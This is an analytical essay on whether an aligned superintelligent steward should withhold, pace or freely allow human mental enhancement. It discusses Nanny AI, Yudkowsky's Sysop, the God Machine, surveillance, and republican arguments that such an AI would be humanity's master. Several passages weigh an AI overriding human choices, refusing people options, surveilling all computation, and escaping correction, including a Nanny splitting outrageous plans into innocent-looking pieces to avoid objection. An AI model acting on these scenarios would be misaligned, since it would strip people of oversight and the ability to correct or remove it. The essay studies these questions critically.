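Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, he suggests people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ending its rule. If they solved the problems after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, says such an AI's rule could end at a set time, end under set conditions, or never end,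 which would amount to withholding enhancement.

A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to whether people are ready. A condition can be tied to the reason for the delay, but someone has to judge when people have met it. With either one, the delay can last longer than planned. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, summarised Goertzel's proposal on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Richard Kennaway replied that temporary measures strongly tend to stay in place. For example, Britain's income tax, introduced in 1842, still expires every year and Parliament renews it each time.

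The Nanny is poorly suited to enhancement in stages. Its own intelligence would stay roughly fixed while people slowly caught up with it. Its goals would then give it a reason to stop them, because people as intelligent as the Nanny could develop technologies that threatened its work. It would have to halt enhancement somewhere below its own level or hand over control early. A steward that could improve itself would avoid this conflict, but people would then depend on its goals staying the same through every improvement.

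Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, raised a more basic objection. According to TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, they argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in building a fully aligned AI. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger version of this objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a fully aligned AI. He thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically improved itself, and the Nanny would not improve itself in that way.

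Replying to Althaus, the commenter jimrandomh argued that limiting the Nanny's intelligence removes little of the difficulty. Its goals could still drift as the world changed and its definitions stopped fitting. The rule about majority opposition has large gaps because people's objections depend heavily on how someone presents an action. The Nanny could divide an outrageous plan into innocent-looking pieces, or people might come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. Its openness to correction is also a weakness, because people could talk it into a worse reading of its goals as well as a better one.

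These criticisms seem right, and they undercut the hope that a Nanny would be an easy way to gain time. They matter less for a steward that is already aligned, since its builders must have solved those problems. But such a steward cannot justify slow enhancement by arguing that nobody knows how to build a better AI. Its reasons have to concern the people it would enhance or the defences that are not yet ready.

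### Speed limits and moral enhancement

The simplest pacing rule is a speed limit. If, for illustration, people needed five years to get used to each doubling of their abilities, a tenfold gain (about 3.3 doublings) would take about 17 years. The rule treats everyone alike and doesn't require judging anyone's character, which makes it hard to use to reward friends or punish critics.

For security, any time limit on enhancement should be measured in ordinary calendar time rather than the time the enhanced person experiences. An uploaded mind running at ten times normal speed would experience 17 years in about 20 months. That might be long enough for the person to mature, but everyone else would have had only 20 months to write laws, train investigators and build defences.

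A speed limit helps most against the danger Wei Dai describes, in which decent people become disoriented. It only delays an attack by someone who already wants to destroy civilisation. The delay is worthwhile if people use the 17 years to build defences, so a steward would do better to allow each doubling only once a particular defence is in place, such as a working system for detecting new pathogens.

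A steward could instead insist on moral enhancement first, as Persson and Savulescu's argument suggests. This would at least address the motives of would-be attackers. But it would also change the judgment people use to decide whether a change is good, so Wei Dai's worry applies especially strongly. For example, people who had become much more trusting might approve of the treatment for that reason.

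Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, think that shifting personality traits by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good overall. Very trusting people are easy to exploit, and some narcissism may be useful in an entrepreneur or a politician. Althaus and Baumann would rather reduce the number of extreme cases, for example by not selecting embryos whose genetic scores for malevolent traits are above the 99th percentile, which would barely change the average person. A steward that took the same approach with adults would first have to find the extreme cases.

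### Screening for malevolent traits

Althaus and Baumann define malevolence as high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, and Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. They think screening the first people to be uploaded would be crucial, because those people could shape everything that followed. They compare this to a security clearance, which invades privacy in a way that would be unacceptable for a routine job.

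Current tests for malevolence are not good enough. Most are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever malevolent person can lie. Asking friends and colleagues helps, but the person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would probably have to develop them on diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from the people of most concern. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people control their impulses, stay out of prison and never see a psychiatrist.

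Even an honest candidate might mislead the examiners. *What is malevolence?*, a review of research on malevolent traits, points out that highly narcissistic people often believe their own story about saving the world, and that malevolent traits can coexist with real moral convictions. It also suggests that these traits are fairly common. Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of people, and about 3% of respondents to one set of online surveys gave answers that would be worrying in someone with great influence over very powerful AI.

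Suppose that 3% of people have worrying traits, and that a much better test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, it would stop 27 of the 30 people with those traits, let three through, and wrongly turn away about 49 others. That is a good trade-off for a small first group. Applied to 8 billion people, the same test would let through 24 million people with worrying traits and wrongly refuse about 390 million others.

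Very few of those 24 million would want to end civilisation, so the earlier example of 80 would-be destroyers is more useful for assessing that danger. If each has a 1% yearly chance of success and the test stops 90% of them, eight remain, and the yearly risk falls from 55% to about 8%. But these people have the most reason to cheat on the test. If half of the 80 cheated successfully, 40 would remain and the risk would be 33%.

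Some destroyers might have no unusual traits. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and describes many followers of fanatical movements as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Such people would probably pass a personality test, and some would adopt their ideology only after enhancement. A test for dangerous beliefs might catch more of them, but the steward could use it to exclude people who disagreed with the steward. Althaus and Baumann see a similar danger in personality tests, which governments might use to brand opponents as psychopaths or to select against rebelliousness and independence by calling them antisocial.

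### What a trial group can show

With a trial, the steward doesn't need to judge anyone's character. It enhances a small group, watches what its members do, and offers enhancement to more people if nothing goes wrong. A trial without incident proves less if the feared event is rare.

Suppose the steward enhances 1,000 people and observes them for 10 years, a total of 10,000 person-years, without a serious incident. If each person has the same chance *p* of causing an incident in any year, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The trial therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 per person per year. Among 8 billion people, that rate would mean 2.4 million serious incidents a year.

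The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the trial cannot show this. Larger trials do better:

| People enhanced for 10 years without an incident | 95% upper bound per person per year | Incidents a year this would allow among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 1 million | 24,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 100 million | 240 |

To bring the last column down to one incident a year, the steward would need 24 billion person-years without an incident, which would take three years with all of humanity enhanced. By then everyone would already have the enhancement that the trial was supposed to make safe. So a trial cannot rule out a danger from a handful of people worldwide if one success is enough to end civilisation.

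Trials are better at finding common problems. If enhancement caused 1% of people to visibly lose their moral bearings within 10 years, the chance that a group of 1,000 would include no such case is only about 0.004%. A trial is therefore far more likely to detect the problem Wei Dai worries about than a few determined killers, although it would miss a change that took 30 years to appear.

Expanding in stages also limits the damage while people learn. After a trial of 1,000 people with no incidents, the upper bound is about 30 incidents a year among the next 100,000. After 10 years with no incidents in that group, it is about 30 a year among the next 10 million. A steward could probably cope with 30 laboratory break-ins a year but not with 30 engineered pandemics, so the method works only for harms from which people can recover.

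The calculation makes the unlikely assumptions that the first group resembles the people enhanced later and behaves normally under observation. Careful vetting would make the first group unusually safe, and a patient attacker would behave well for 10 years and wait for monitoring to relax. Some dangers, such as an arms race between rival groups, require large numbers of enhanced people and would not appear in a group of 1,000.

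### Who goes first

Vetting also creates a political problem. If the first 1,000 people thought ten times faster than normal, each would have a century of thinking time during a 10-year trial. They would be the obvious people to advise the steward and to decide who was ready to join them. Althaus and Baumann warn that dominant classes could use genetic enhancement to cement their power. The first group could easily cement its own power if it wrote the entrance test for the second.

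Two commenters on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* disagreed about whether such a gap in power is dangerous in itself. One argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism happened mainly because one side was much stronger, and that no one should rely on the strong staying benevolent, because values can drift. The other replied that wars are more likely between equals, and that the period of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 was unusually peaceful. On this view, the values of whoever holds the power matter most.

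The American example offers limited reassurance because it lasted only 25 years and other large countries kept their own armies throughout. But enhanced people under a steward would not be the most powerful actors. While the steward remained aligned and far more capable than they were, it could prevent them from conquering anyone. Their power would come from influencing the steward's decisions and from being the only people able to understand and explain those decisions.

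A lottery would reduce this problem. Althaus and Baumann mention that leaders chosen at random are exactly as likely to be malevolent as the general population, so random selection may be better than a contest that favours the ruthless. It would also make the trial more informative, because the participants would resemble the people enhanced later. The steward should draw names from the whole population and let people decline, rather than choose among volunteers, since *What is malevolence?* considers it plausible that malevolent people are more motivated to seek power.

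The drawback is that the group would be less carefully chosen. At a rate of 3%, about 30 of the 1,000 would have worrying traits, though the group would still be very unlikely to include one of the 80 would-be destroyers. A steward could watch 1,000 people closely and still exclude the clearest cases of malevolence. It could also set the terms of the next stage before the first began, and give the first group no say in who came next.

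A shorter trial with more people would also reduce the head start. Enhancing 10,000 people for one year yields the same 10,000 person-years as enhancing 1,000 people for 10 years, so a clean record gives the same upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The first group would gain 10 years of thinking time instead of 100. But the steward would expose ten times as many people to an untested change, and it would learn nothing about harms that take longer than a year to appear.

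## The case for restraining harmful acts and leaving enhancement free

Every form of pacing makes people wait, including the vast majority who would never hurt anyone. An aligned AI could avoid this by giving people whatever mental enhancements they want and blocking harmful acts directly. It would not need to test anyone's character, run trials or decide who goes first, but it would have to be extraordinarily good at preventing harm.

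### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined such a guard and called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would be a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter people use. Just as an operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory, the Sysop would make it impossible to kill, injure or alter people without their permission. Yudkowsky places it somewhere between a "wish-granting genie" and a law of physics.

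People might hardly notice a restraint that applies only to harmful acts. In Yudkowsky's example, someone can do anything they like with the matter they control until they try to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. They then get an "illegal operation" error, and nothing else happens to them.

The Sysop would not limit how far people could enhance themselves. It would even make them superintelligent on request, if the request broke none of its rules. It would refuse to kill someone, to upgrade a person against their will, or to give anyone more than their share of the Solar System. Yudkowsky suggests dividing the available matter equally among everyone alive at the start. Anyone who then created a new person would have to give them enough to live on. An uploaded person who made a hundred copies would have a larger team, but no more matter or energy than before.

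Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to solve two problems he found in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads who live in independent communities called polises, which are at peace. Yudkowsky doubts that the peace would last if weapons were stronger than defences, because a single aggressor is enough to start a war. He compares founding new polises to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new polis had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, for example, the chance of finding none among 500 would be less than 1%.

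If defences were stronger than weapons, the polises would be safe from each other, but the people inside them might not be safe from their own rulers. The rulers of a closed polis could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Yudkowsky calls this a "hell polis". With a Sysop underneath every community, communities could still have many different rules, but none that allowed conquest or torture.

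Yudkowsky treats the Sysop as a means to an end. He would drop the idea if someone showed that neither problem was real, or that no single entity could be trusted with so much power. He thinks people fear concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI would not share this tendency unless someone gave it one. This argument is less reassuring about an AI that learns from human writing, which might pick up the tendency there. Honest mistakes would also remain a danger, since a Sysop with a slightly wrong definition of harm would enforce that definition everywhere.

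He later gave up the view that a superintelligence should grant whatever people ask, which led to his warning about devil's offers. But he was warning mainly about people ruining themselves. Someone could accept the warning, and want the steward to hand out new powers more slowly, while still thinking the Sysop had the right way of protecting people from each other.

### The God Machine

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe a thought experiment about a computer, the "God Machine", that stops intentions, whereas the Sysop stops acts. The machine monitors every human being's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea without their noticing. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft and tax evasion, because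 interfering with freedom is itself bad and only preventing something worse can justify it.

Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future. They use it to ask whether there is a rational objection to preventing terrible crimes so completely. In an earlier paper, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they point out that people are not free to commit serious crimes even now, since the law forbids them. The machine would make these crimes impossible, and they think the absence of victims would outweigh any loss.

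They also argue that people who never want to commit such crimes would remain free, just as someone who chooses to stay in a room, unaware that the door is locked, stays there freely. Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* that a person whose government has secretly cancelled their passport has lost something valuable, even if they never try to travel. Both examples seem right, because a person can act freely and still have lost an option. But unlike the option to travel, the option to commit murder isn't worth having, so the passport example counts against the machine only if it blocks more than grave wrongs.

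Harris expects that it would, because a machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself and might reason its way to other interventions. He imagines it deciding that pleasure leads people into temptation, and engineering future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The example is far-fetched, but a guard against enhanced people would need wide discretion, because a fixed list that forbids killing cannot name every method of killing that a brilliant person might invent.

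Another reason to guard against harmful acts rather than intentions is to protect freedom of thought. The law professor Michael Rich uses the term "impossibility structures" for measures that make a crime impossible to commit, and Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, weighs their benefits against harm to autonomy, privacy and bodily integrity. In an op-ed quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, he accepts that nobody has a right to commit crimes but worries that perfect prevention threatens people's right to be free in their thoughts, "even when those thoughts turn to crime". He makes an exception for strict-liability crimes, which people can commit without guilty intent.

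A novelist who plans a perfect murder for a book, or an angry man who considers murder and decides against it, has done nothing that needs stopping. The Sysop could leave both of them alone, but the God Machine would have to work out which thoughts were about to become decisions.

A drawback of restraining only harmful acts is that people who can no longer act on an immoral motive may still have it, as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out. Someone the Sysop stops can try again with a different method and a better idea of what the Sysop looks for.

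### How people outgrow accountability

Even a good guard against harmful acts would leave many offenses to the courts. The God Machine, for instance, would ignore tax evasion, but a greatly enhanced tax evader might bankrupt a country. To hold such a person accountable, other people have to detect the harm, attribute it to someone, understand why that person did it, and impose a sanction. Each of these steps becomes harder as the person's abilities exceed those of the people judging them.

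**Detection** depends on recognising that something is wrong. Auditors find fraud by looking for known patterns, and an enhanced fraudster could devise a scheme that fits none of them. A poisoner could imitate a natural disease. People would notice a large disaster, but it may then be too late to do anything except look for its cause.

**Attribution** is harder because a clever planner can act through others. One person might design a protein, a second manufacture it and a third ship it, all believing that they were working on a vaccine. Uploading adds another problem, because a hundred copies of one person would share the same skills, habits and memories up to the moment of copying. If one copy committed a crime, investigators might be certain that one of the hundred was guilty but have no idea which, and punishing all of them could mean punishing 99 innocent people.

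Motive matters because it separates murder from an accident or a justified emergency measure. Jurors usually judge it by imagining what they would have been thinking in the defendant's place. Suppose an enhanced engineer opens a dam and drowns a village, then explains in forty technical steps that this prevented a worse flood. If no juror can follow the explanation, the jury can only decide whether the engineer seems trustworthy, and a skilled manipulator would seem very trustworthy. An uploaded defendant might also delete the memory of planning the crime and then sincerely deny it.

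Sanctions have to reach the offender and matter to them. A ten-year prison sentence would feel like a century to an uploaded mind running at ten times normal speed, and like one year to a mind running at a tenth of normal speed. A court would therefore need control of the hardware to set a meaningful sentence. It would also have to find any hidden backup copies. Even then, people might hesitate to punish the only person able to run their power grid.

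Motive would probably be the first thing to become impossible to judge, since understanding it depends almost entirely on following the person's reasoning. Physical results are easier to establish, because a court of ordinary people can still count the dead and find out who opened the dam. Courts could therefore rely more on strict liability and hold greatly enhanced people responsible for the damage they cause, whatever they say they intended. That would be harsh on the engineer if the forty steps were correct.

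### Accountability to the steward and to everyone else

A steward far more capable than enhanced people could still hold them to account, because it could detect the fraud, identify the guilty copy, follow the forty steps and control the hardware. Enhanced people would therefore stop being accountable to ordinary courts and voters long before they stopped being accountable to the steward.

Restraining only harmful acts would prevent most harm, but it would shift control to the steward. Suppose the steward stops a biologist from ordering equipment and tells a court that she was planning a pandemic. If the judges cannot follow the evidence, they can only accept the steward's word. The steward would be policeman, witness and, in effect, judge, and nobody could hold it to account for a mistaken or dishonest accusation.

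Some evidence is hard to find but easy to check. If the steward says the biologist has hidden a vial of smallpox under her floor, the court can send someone to look. Accusations about plans that have not yet produced a vial are much harder to check. Free enhancement offers a remedy for this that withholding does not, since judges, defence lawyers and journalists could become enhanced too. An enhanced lawyer might find a flaw in the steward's case and explain it to a jury. People who chose to remain unenhanced would still depend on experts, as jurors do now in complicated medical cases, but they could at least choose among experts who disagreed.

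Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the God Machine and decide borderline cases, such as whether the machine should start blocking a type of act that had become more common. There would also be permanent lists of forbidden and permitted acts. If the members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would intervene in their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power.

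A permanent ban on torture is attractive, and many constitutions put some rights beyond the reach of a simple majority, but a constitution cannot alter the thoughts of the people debating it. An assembly is a poor check on a machine that can make its members forget their objections, and citizens could not complain about a wrongful intervention they never noticed. The Sysop's error message is much better in this respect, because people who receive one know that the Sysop has blocked them and can appeal. The steward could also publish a log of every act it blocked, omitting details that would help an attacker.

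### Coverage, speed and a lasting lead

A steward could make free enhancement safe only if it could see every place where someone could prepare a catastrophe. The Sysop has this coverage because everything people do passes through it. Yudkowsky expects it to keep a presence even on an Earth inhabited only by people who had refused uploading, to ensure that nobody there attacked the others or built an AI in order to torment it. A spacecraft that left the Solar System without the steward on board would be outside its coverage, which would be dangerous if the passengers could return with new weapons.

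The steward would also have to act before the harm was done. Enhanced attackers would plan much faster, but many of the physical steps, such as growing bacteria, would take as long as ever. The steward would therefore have time to respond to physical attacks, but it might have almost none if an attack were carried out entirely by computer.

The hardest requirement is a lasting lead in ability. Suppose the steward starts 1,000 times as capable as an enhanced person. If people keep enhancing themselves and the steward doesn't improve, ten doublings will close the gap. Limiting people to one doubling every five years would make that take 50 years, but this approach sets no speed limit. The steward must therefore improve at least as fast as the people it guards, or cap enhancement below its own level. A cap would be a form of withholding, though it might affect nobody for a very long time.

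Groups could catch up sooner than individuals. If abilities added together, 1,000 enhanced people could match a steward a thousand times as capable as each of them. The 80 would-be destroyers in the earlier example would have only 8% of the steward's ability even if they all worked together, but a popular movement of a million people would greatly exceed it.

In the long run, ability might depend mostly on how much matter and energy a mind can use. If the steward kept 1% of the Solar System's resources and 8 billion people shared the rest equally, the steward would have about 80 million times as much as any one person. But a coalition of 1% of the population would have about as much as the steward. The steward could therefore keep a lead over every individual fairly easily, but to keep a lead over every possible coalition, it would need more than half of all resources or some other advantage.

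The Sysop has another advantage, since it controls the hardware on which its possible opponents run, and a program does not escape its operating system merely by being larger. However, hackers regularly find flaws in real operating systems, and a million superintelligent people with centuries to spare would be better at finding them than any hackers before them.

Enhanced people could also build an AI more capable than the steward. The steward would have to prevent this, or at least inspect every powerful AI before anyone used it, so even the freest version of this approach restricts some research. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) surveys ways to make every AI safe. One option is a single AI that allows others to exist but limits the danger they pose, which is close to how a steward would treat enhanced people. Another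 is a network of many AIs that police each other. A network would not depend on one AI staying more capable than the rest, but Yudkowsky's first problem would return if one member could attack faster than the others could respond.

### How reliable the guard must be

Suppose each of the 80 would-be destroyers makes one attempt a year, and any attempt the steward misses ends civilisation. Over a century there would be 8,000 attempts. If the steward misses each one with probability *q*, it stops them all with probability (1 − *q*)^8,000. To keep the total risk below 1%, *q* can be no more than about 1 in 800,000.

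In the earlier calculations, each attacker had a 1% chance of success in a year. If only 1 in 100 missed attempts would succeed, because most attackers make mistakes, the steward could miss 100 times as many at the same risk. If there were more attackers, it would have to miss a much smaller share of attempts.

| Attempts a year | Highest acceptable miss rate if every missed attempt succeeds | Highest acceptable miss rate if 1 in 100 missed attempts succeeds |
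|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 800,000 |

Several barriers together might achieve a miss rate of 1 in 800,000, even though that sounds impossible for any police force. If the steward screened orders for materials, monitored laboratories and watched for new diseases, and each barrier independently missed 1 attack in 100, only 1 in a million would get past all three. The risk over the century would then be about 0.8%.

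The argument is weakest in assuming that the barriers fail independently, because enhancement threatens the guard mainly by making them fail together. Ordinary criminals might defeat one barrier by luck and then fail at the next, but an enhanced attacker would look for a single flaw that defeats them all, such as a way to corrupt the steward's records. If attackers found such a flaw in just 1 attempt in 1,000, at least one attack would almost certainly succeed within the century.

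People would also struggle to know whether the steward was reliable enough. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 attempt in 800,000, they would need to see it stop about 2.4 million in a row. At 80 real attempts a year, that would take 30,000 years. The steward could instead invite enhanced people to stage harmless mock attacks and reward anyone who got through. With 240,000 mock attacks a year, the test would take a decade, but it would prove little unless the volunteers were as clever and determined as real attackers. Such volunteers would be easier to find if enhancement were unrestricted.

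A steward that was very sensitive to possible attacks would also block innocent people. Suppose each of 8 billion people does one thing a day that could be a step towards an attack, such as buying a chemical or running a large simulation. That makes about 2.9 trillion acts a year. If the steward wrongly blocked one in a million, it would block 2.9 million innocent acts a year, or more than 36,000 for each real attempt. If people who were blocked got an error message and could appeal quickly, this would be a minor nuisance that affected a given person about once in 2,700 years. If the steward arrested people instead, it would make 2.9 million wrongful arrests a year.

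A steward can be more cautious when its interventions are gentler, so the Sysop's error message has a practical advantage over ordinary policing, as well as being kinder.

### Surveillance as the price

Free enhancement would require more surveillance than any society has had. Bostrom, who imagined the High-tech Panopticon, told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He meant that the paper describes what general protection against dangerous inventions would require. In an online exchange about *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critic of the proposal and a defender of Bostrom agree that he offers a reason for such surveillance without settling whether it should be adopted. The defender also accepts that surveillance and totalitarianism carry enormous risks.

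The Panopticon's cameras and microphones would not be enough for a world with uploads. To prevent a hell polis, the steward would have to know what was happening inside every powerful computer, since the victims might exist only as programs. No large computation could be private, including the minds of uploaded people. If an uploaded person imagined a victim in enough detail, the imagined victim might be conscious, which would make the fantasy a crime. Policing acts would then require policing thoughts, which would remove the distinction that makes the Sysop more appealing than the God Machine.

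Persson and Savulescu are not troubled by the loss of privacy. They note that billions of people believe in a God who knows all their thoughts, yet nobody complains that this God violates a right to privacy, and they suggest that perhaps there is no such right. But believers generally think that God is perfectly good and cannot make mistakes, and we have no such assurance about a machine. Persson and Savulescu consider this objection and reply that a God who permits the torture of children may not be perfectly good either. Even if that is so, it gives us no reason to trust the machine.

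People object to surveillance partly because others might use what they learn to blackmail, mock or persecute them. A steward could avoid much of this by letting no human see the recordings and deleting everything irrelevant to its task. The people it watched could not easily confirm that it had done so, and some would avoid unpopular opinions just in case.

The same equipment could also serve worse purposes. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that any technology that could reliably change people's motives would be more likely to do harm than good, because authoritarian governments could use it to make people docile, and docility is probably easier to produce than virtue. This is a strong objection to human governments building a God Machine, but it has less force against a steward that is already aligned and that nobody else can take over. Sparrow also holds, however,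 that people under such a machine are unfree even if it never intervenes in their lives, because its power over them makes it their master.

A steward that withheld enhancement would still need some surveillance. To stop people from developing enhancements in secret, it would have to watch clinics, implant makers and anyone with a brain scanner. Some unenhanced people would also still want to build weapons. But it could watch far fewer places than a steward that left enhancement free, and it could be less thorough because its opponents would be less able. The additional surveillance is the real drawback of leaving enhancement free, and it would fall on everyone, including people who wanted no enhancement and would gain little from other people's.

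## The case against giving any steward the power to refuse

Withholding, pacing and guarding against harmful acts all leave the final decision to the steward. A fourth group of writers objects to this, drawing on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as having no master. In their view, people are unfree under a steward that can refuse them enhancement, even if the steward is wise and kind and never refuses anyone.

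### The master who never interferes

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave whose benevolent master could thwart any of the slave's plans but chooses not to. Sparrow, who uses the example in replying to Persson and Savulescu, points out that we still feel strongly that the slave is not free.

Many people think freedom means that nobody stops you from doing what you want, which philosophers call negative liberty. On that account, it is hard to say what the slave lacks. Pettit answers that the slave can act only as long as the master allows it, and could lose everything if the master had a change of heart. He calls this condition domination.

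Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition: one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Holding such a power therefore counts as domination even if it is never used. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it or not as they please, and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Even a wise and generous decision can be arbitrary in this sense.

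A decision can be unwelcome without being arbitrary. People who dislike a tax can challenge it in court, argue against it in public and vote out the government that imposed it. Pettit thinks people can be free under laws that restrict them if they can contest those laws more or less effectively.

He also proposes an "eyeball test", which free citizens pass because they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. A slave cannot do this with a master, because the slave always has a reason to keep the master in a good mood.

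### A friendly AI as a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligent AI friendly. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, people would not be free, because the AI would still have power over them, as a kind owner has over a pet.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our own good would be a benevolent dictator. A defender might reply that the AI would first ask people what they wanted and then carry out their wishes, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but thinks a government has to do more than listen. It must also lose power if it fails to persuade its citizens, and their final check on it is the ability to overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence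 that could outwit every attempt.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but argues that the AI would still dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI's design made it unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that making its goals permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent.

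I find the argument less convincing at this point, since a power that nobody could ever want to use seems hardly worth fearing.

 But no real steward would come with such a guarantee, so the weakness makes little practical difference.

Sparrow's paper on friendly AI does not discuss enhancement, but its argument implies that refusing enhancement is worse than most other restrictions. A steward that refuses to enhance anyone preserves the gap in ability that makes it their master, whereas stopping someone from buying plutonium leaves them as able as before to investigate the steward, argue with it and organise against it.

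The other consequence is that granting enhancement may not help. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) recounts another of Pettit's examples, in which a rider lets a bridled horse go wherever it pleases, but the horse is not free because the rider still holds the reins. If a steward is 1,000 times as capable as an ordinary person, someone made ten times as capable still has only a hundredth of the steward's capability. If the steward can also reverse the gain or refuse the next one, that person has as much reason to please it as before. Enhancement would free people only if they could then resist the steward, alone or together, and the steward could not take the enhancement back.

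This is a problem for pacing, because people waiting for their next doubling would be careful not to annoy the steward. The steward would then learn little from their good behaviour about how they would act once they no longer needed its approval. It is also a problem for unrestricted enhancement under a guard like the Sysop. That arrangement is safe only if the guard has a lasting lead in ability, and Sparrow objects to that lead.

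He concludes that people should reconsider doing AI research at all if it might produce a superintelligence. This advice is less useful to people who already live under a steward.

### Moral enhancement and the freedom to do wrong

A steward might offer cognitive enhancement only to people who first accept moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement need not reduce freedom, since moral education also shapes people's motives and nobody thinks it makes them unfree. In his earlier paper, Sparrow answers with an idea from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A teacher works mainly through language and must be ready to justify a lesson with reasons the pupil should accept. The pupil can argue back and may change the teacher's mind. Someone who uses a drug to alter another person's motives treats that person as an object and has to ask only whether the drug works. Sparrow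 concludes that a lesson and a drug could affect freedom differently even if their effects on the brain were identical.

The contrast is too sharp for small children, whose upbringing includes much conditioning, and Sparrow acknowledges that Habermas may exaggerate it. He also accepts that people can freely take such drugs to keep their own resolutions, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. The steward's offer falls between these cases. People would choose the moral treatment themselves, but only one supplier would offer it, and that supplier would set the terms. The choice might be fairly free if people could live well without enhancement, but not if everyone else had accepted and nobody would employ an unenhanced person.

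Harris defends a different kind of freedom, which lies between knowing what is good and doing it. He draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people could not do wrong, doing right would no longer be a choice, and so there would be no virtue in it.

Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with our actions being fully determined, moral enhancement would leave us free and determine us to do good more often. If we are free only because our actions are not fully determined, our freedom would limit how well the treatment could work. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, adds that people may have the capacity to be good and still benefit from help in using it, since temptation often gets in the way.

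Harris's position also depends on which freedom he means. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* separates the freedom to choose a wrong act from the freedom to carry it out. In the novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition the violent Alex to become too sick to act whenever he intends violence, so he keeps the first freedom but loses the second. The article reads Harris as valuing both, because he thinks responsible people must be able to make a real difference to the world. It then asks why that ability should matter more than the harm people would do with it, and finds no adequate answer in Harris, though it is hard to see what the answer could be in the case of murder.

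Harris's argument counts more against the God Machine than against withholding. A person who is refused enhancement can still choose and commit every wrong people commit now. So someone who cares most about the freedom to do wrong might prefer a steward that withholds enhancement to one that grants it and makes crime impossible. Withholding would especially worry a follower of Pettit, however. Harris also holds that people have an obligation to take responsibility for themselves and their world, and withholding would make that obligation harder to meet.

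### Would God be a master too?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the place of the friendly AI. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal. God's goodness would not remove the objection, since Pettit's master is good too. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, yet many people, including some nonbelievers, hope that God does.

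Luck suggests giving up the premise that we ought to want complete freedom. He says we should want "optimal" freedom instead, meaning as much as we can have alongside a power that interferes only when it is right to do so. He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people transform themselves, and their new desires slowly corrupt them until they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity.

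He seems right about that, but the example gives little support for withholding enhancement. The AI in the better future gave people the technology and intervened only when they planned an atrocity. A steward that wanted people to have as much freedom as possible would need to show, before refusing to enhance anyone, that guarding against harmful acts was not enough.

Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children because removing that power would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Gheaus wants parents to use the least dominating arrangement they can. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and the comparison would be awkward for a steward that withheld enhancement indefinitely, because parents normally help their children grow up and lose power over them as they succeed.

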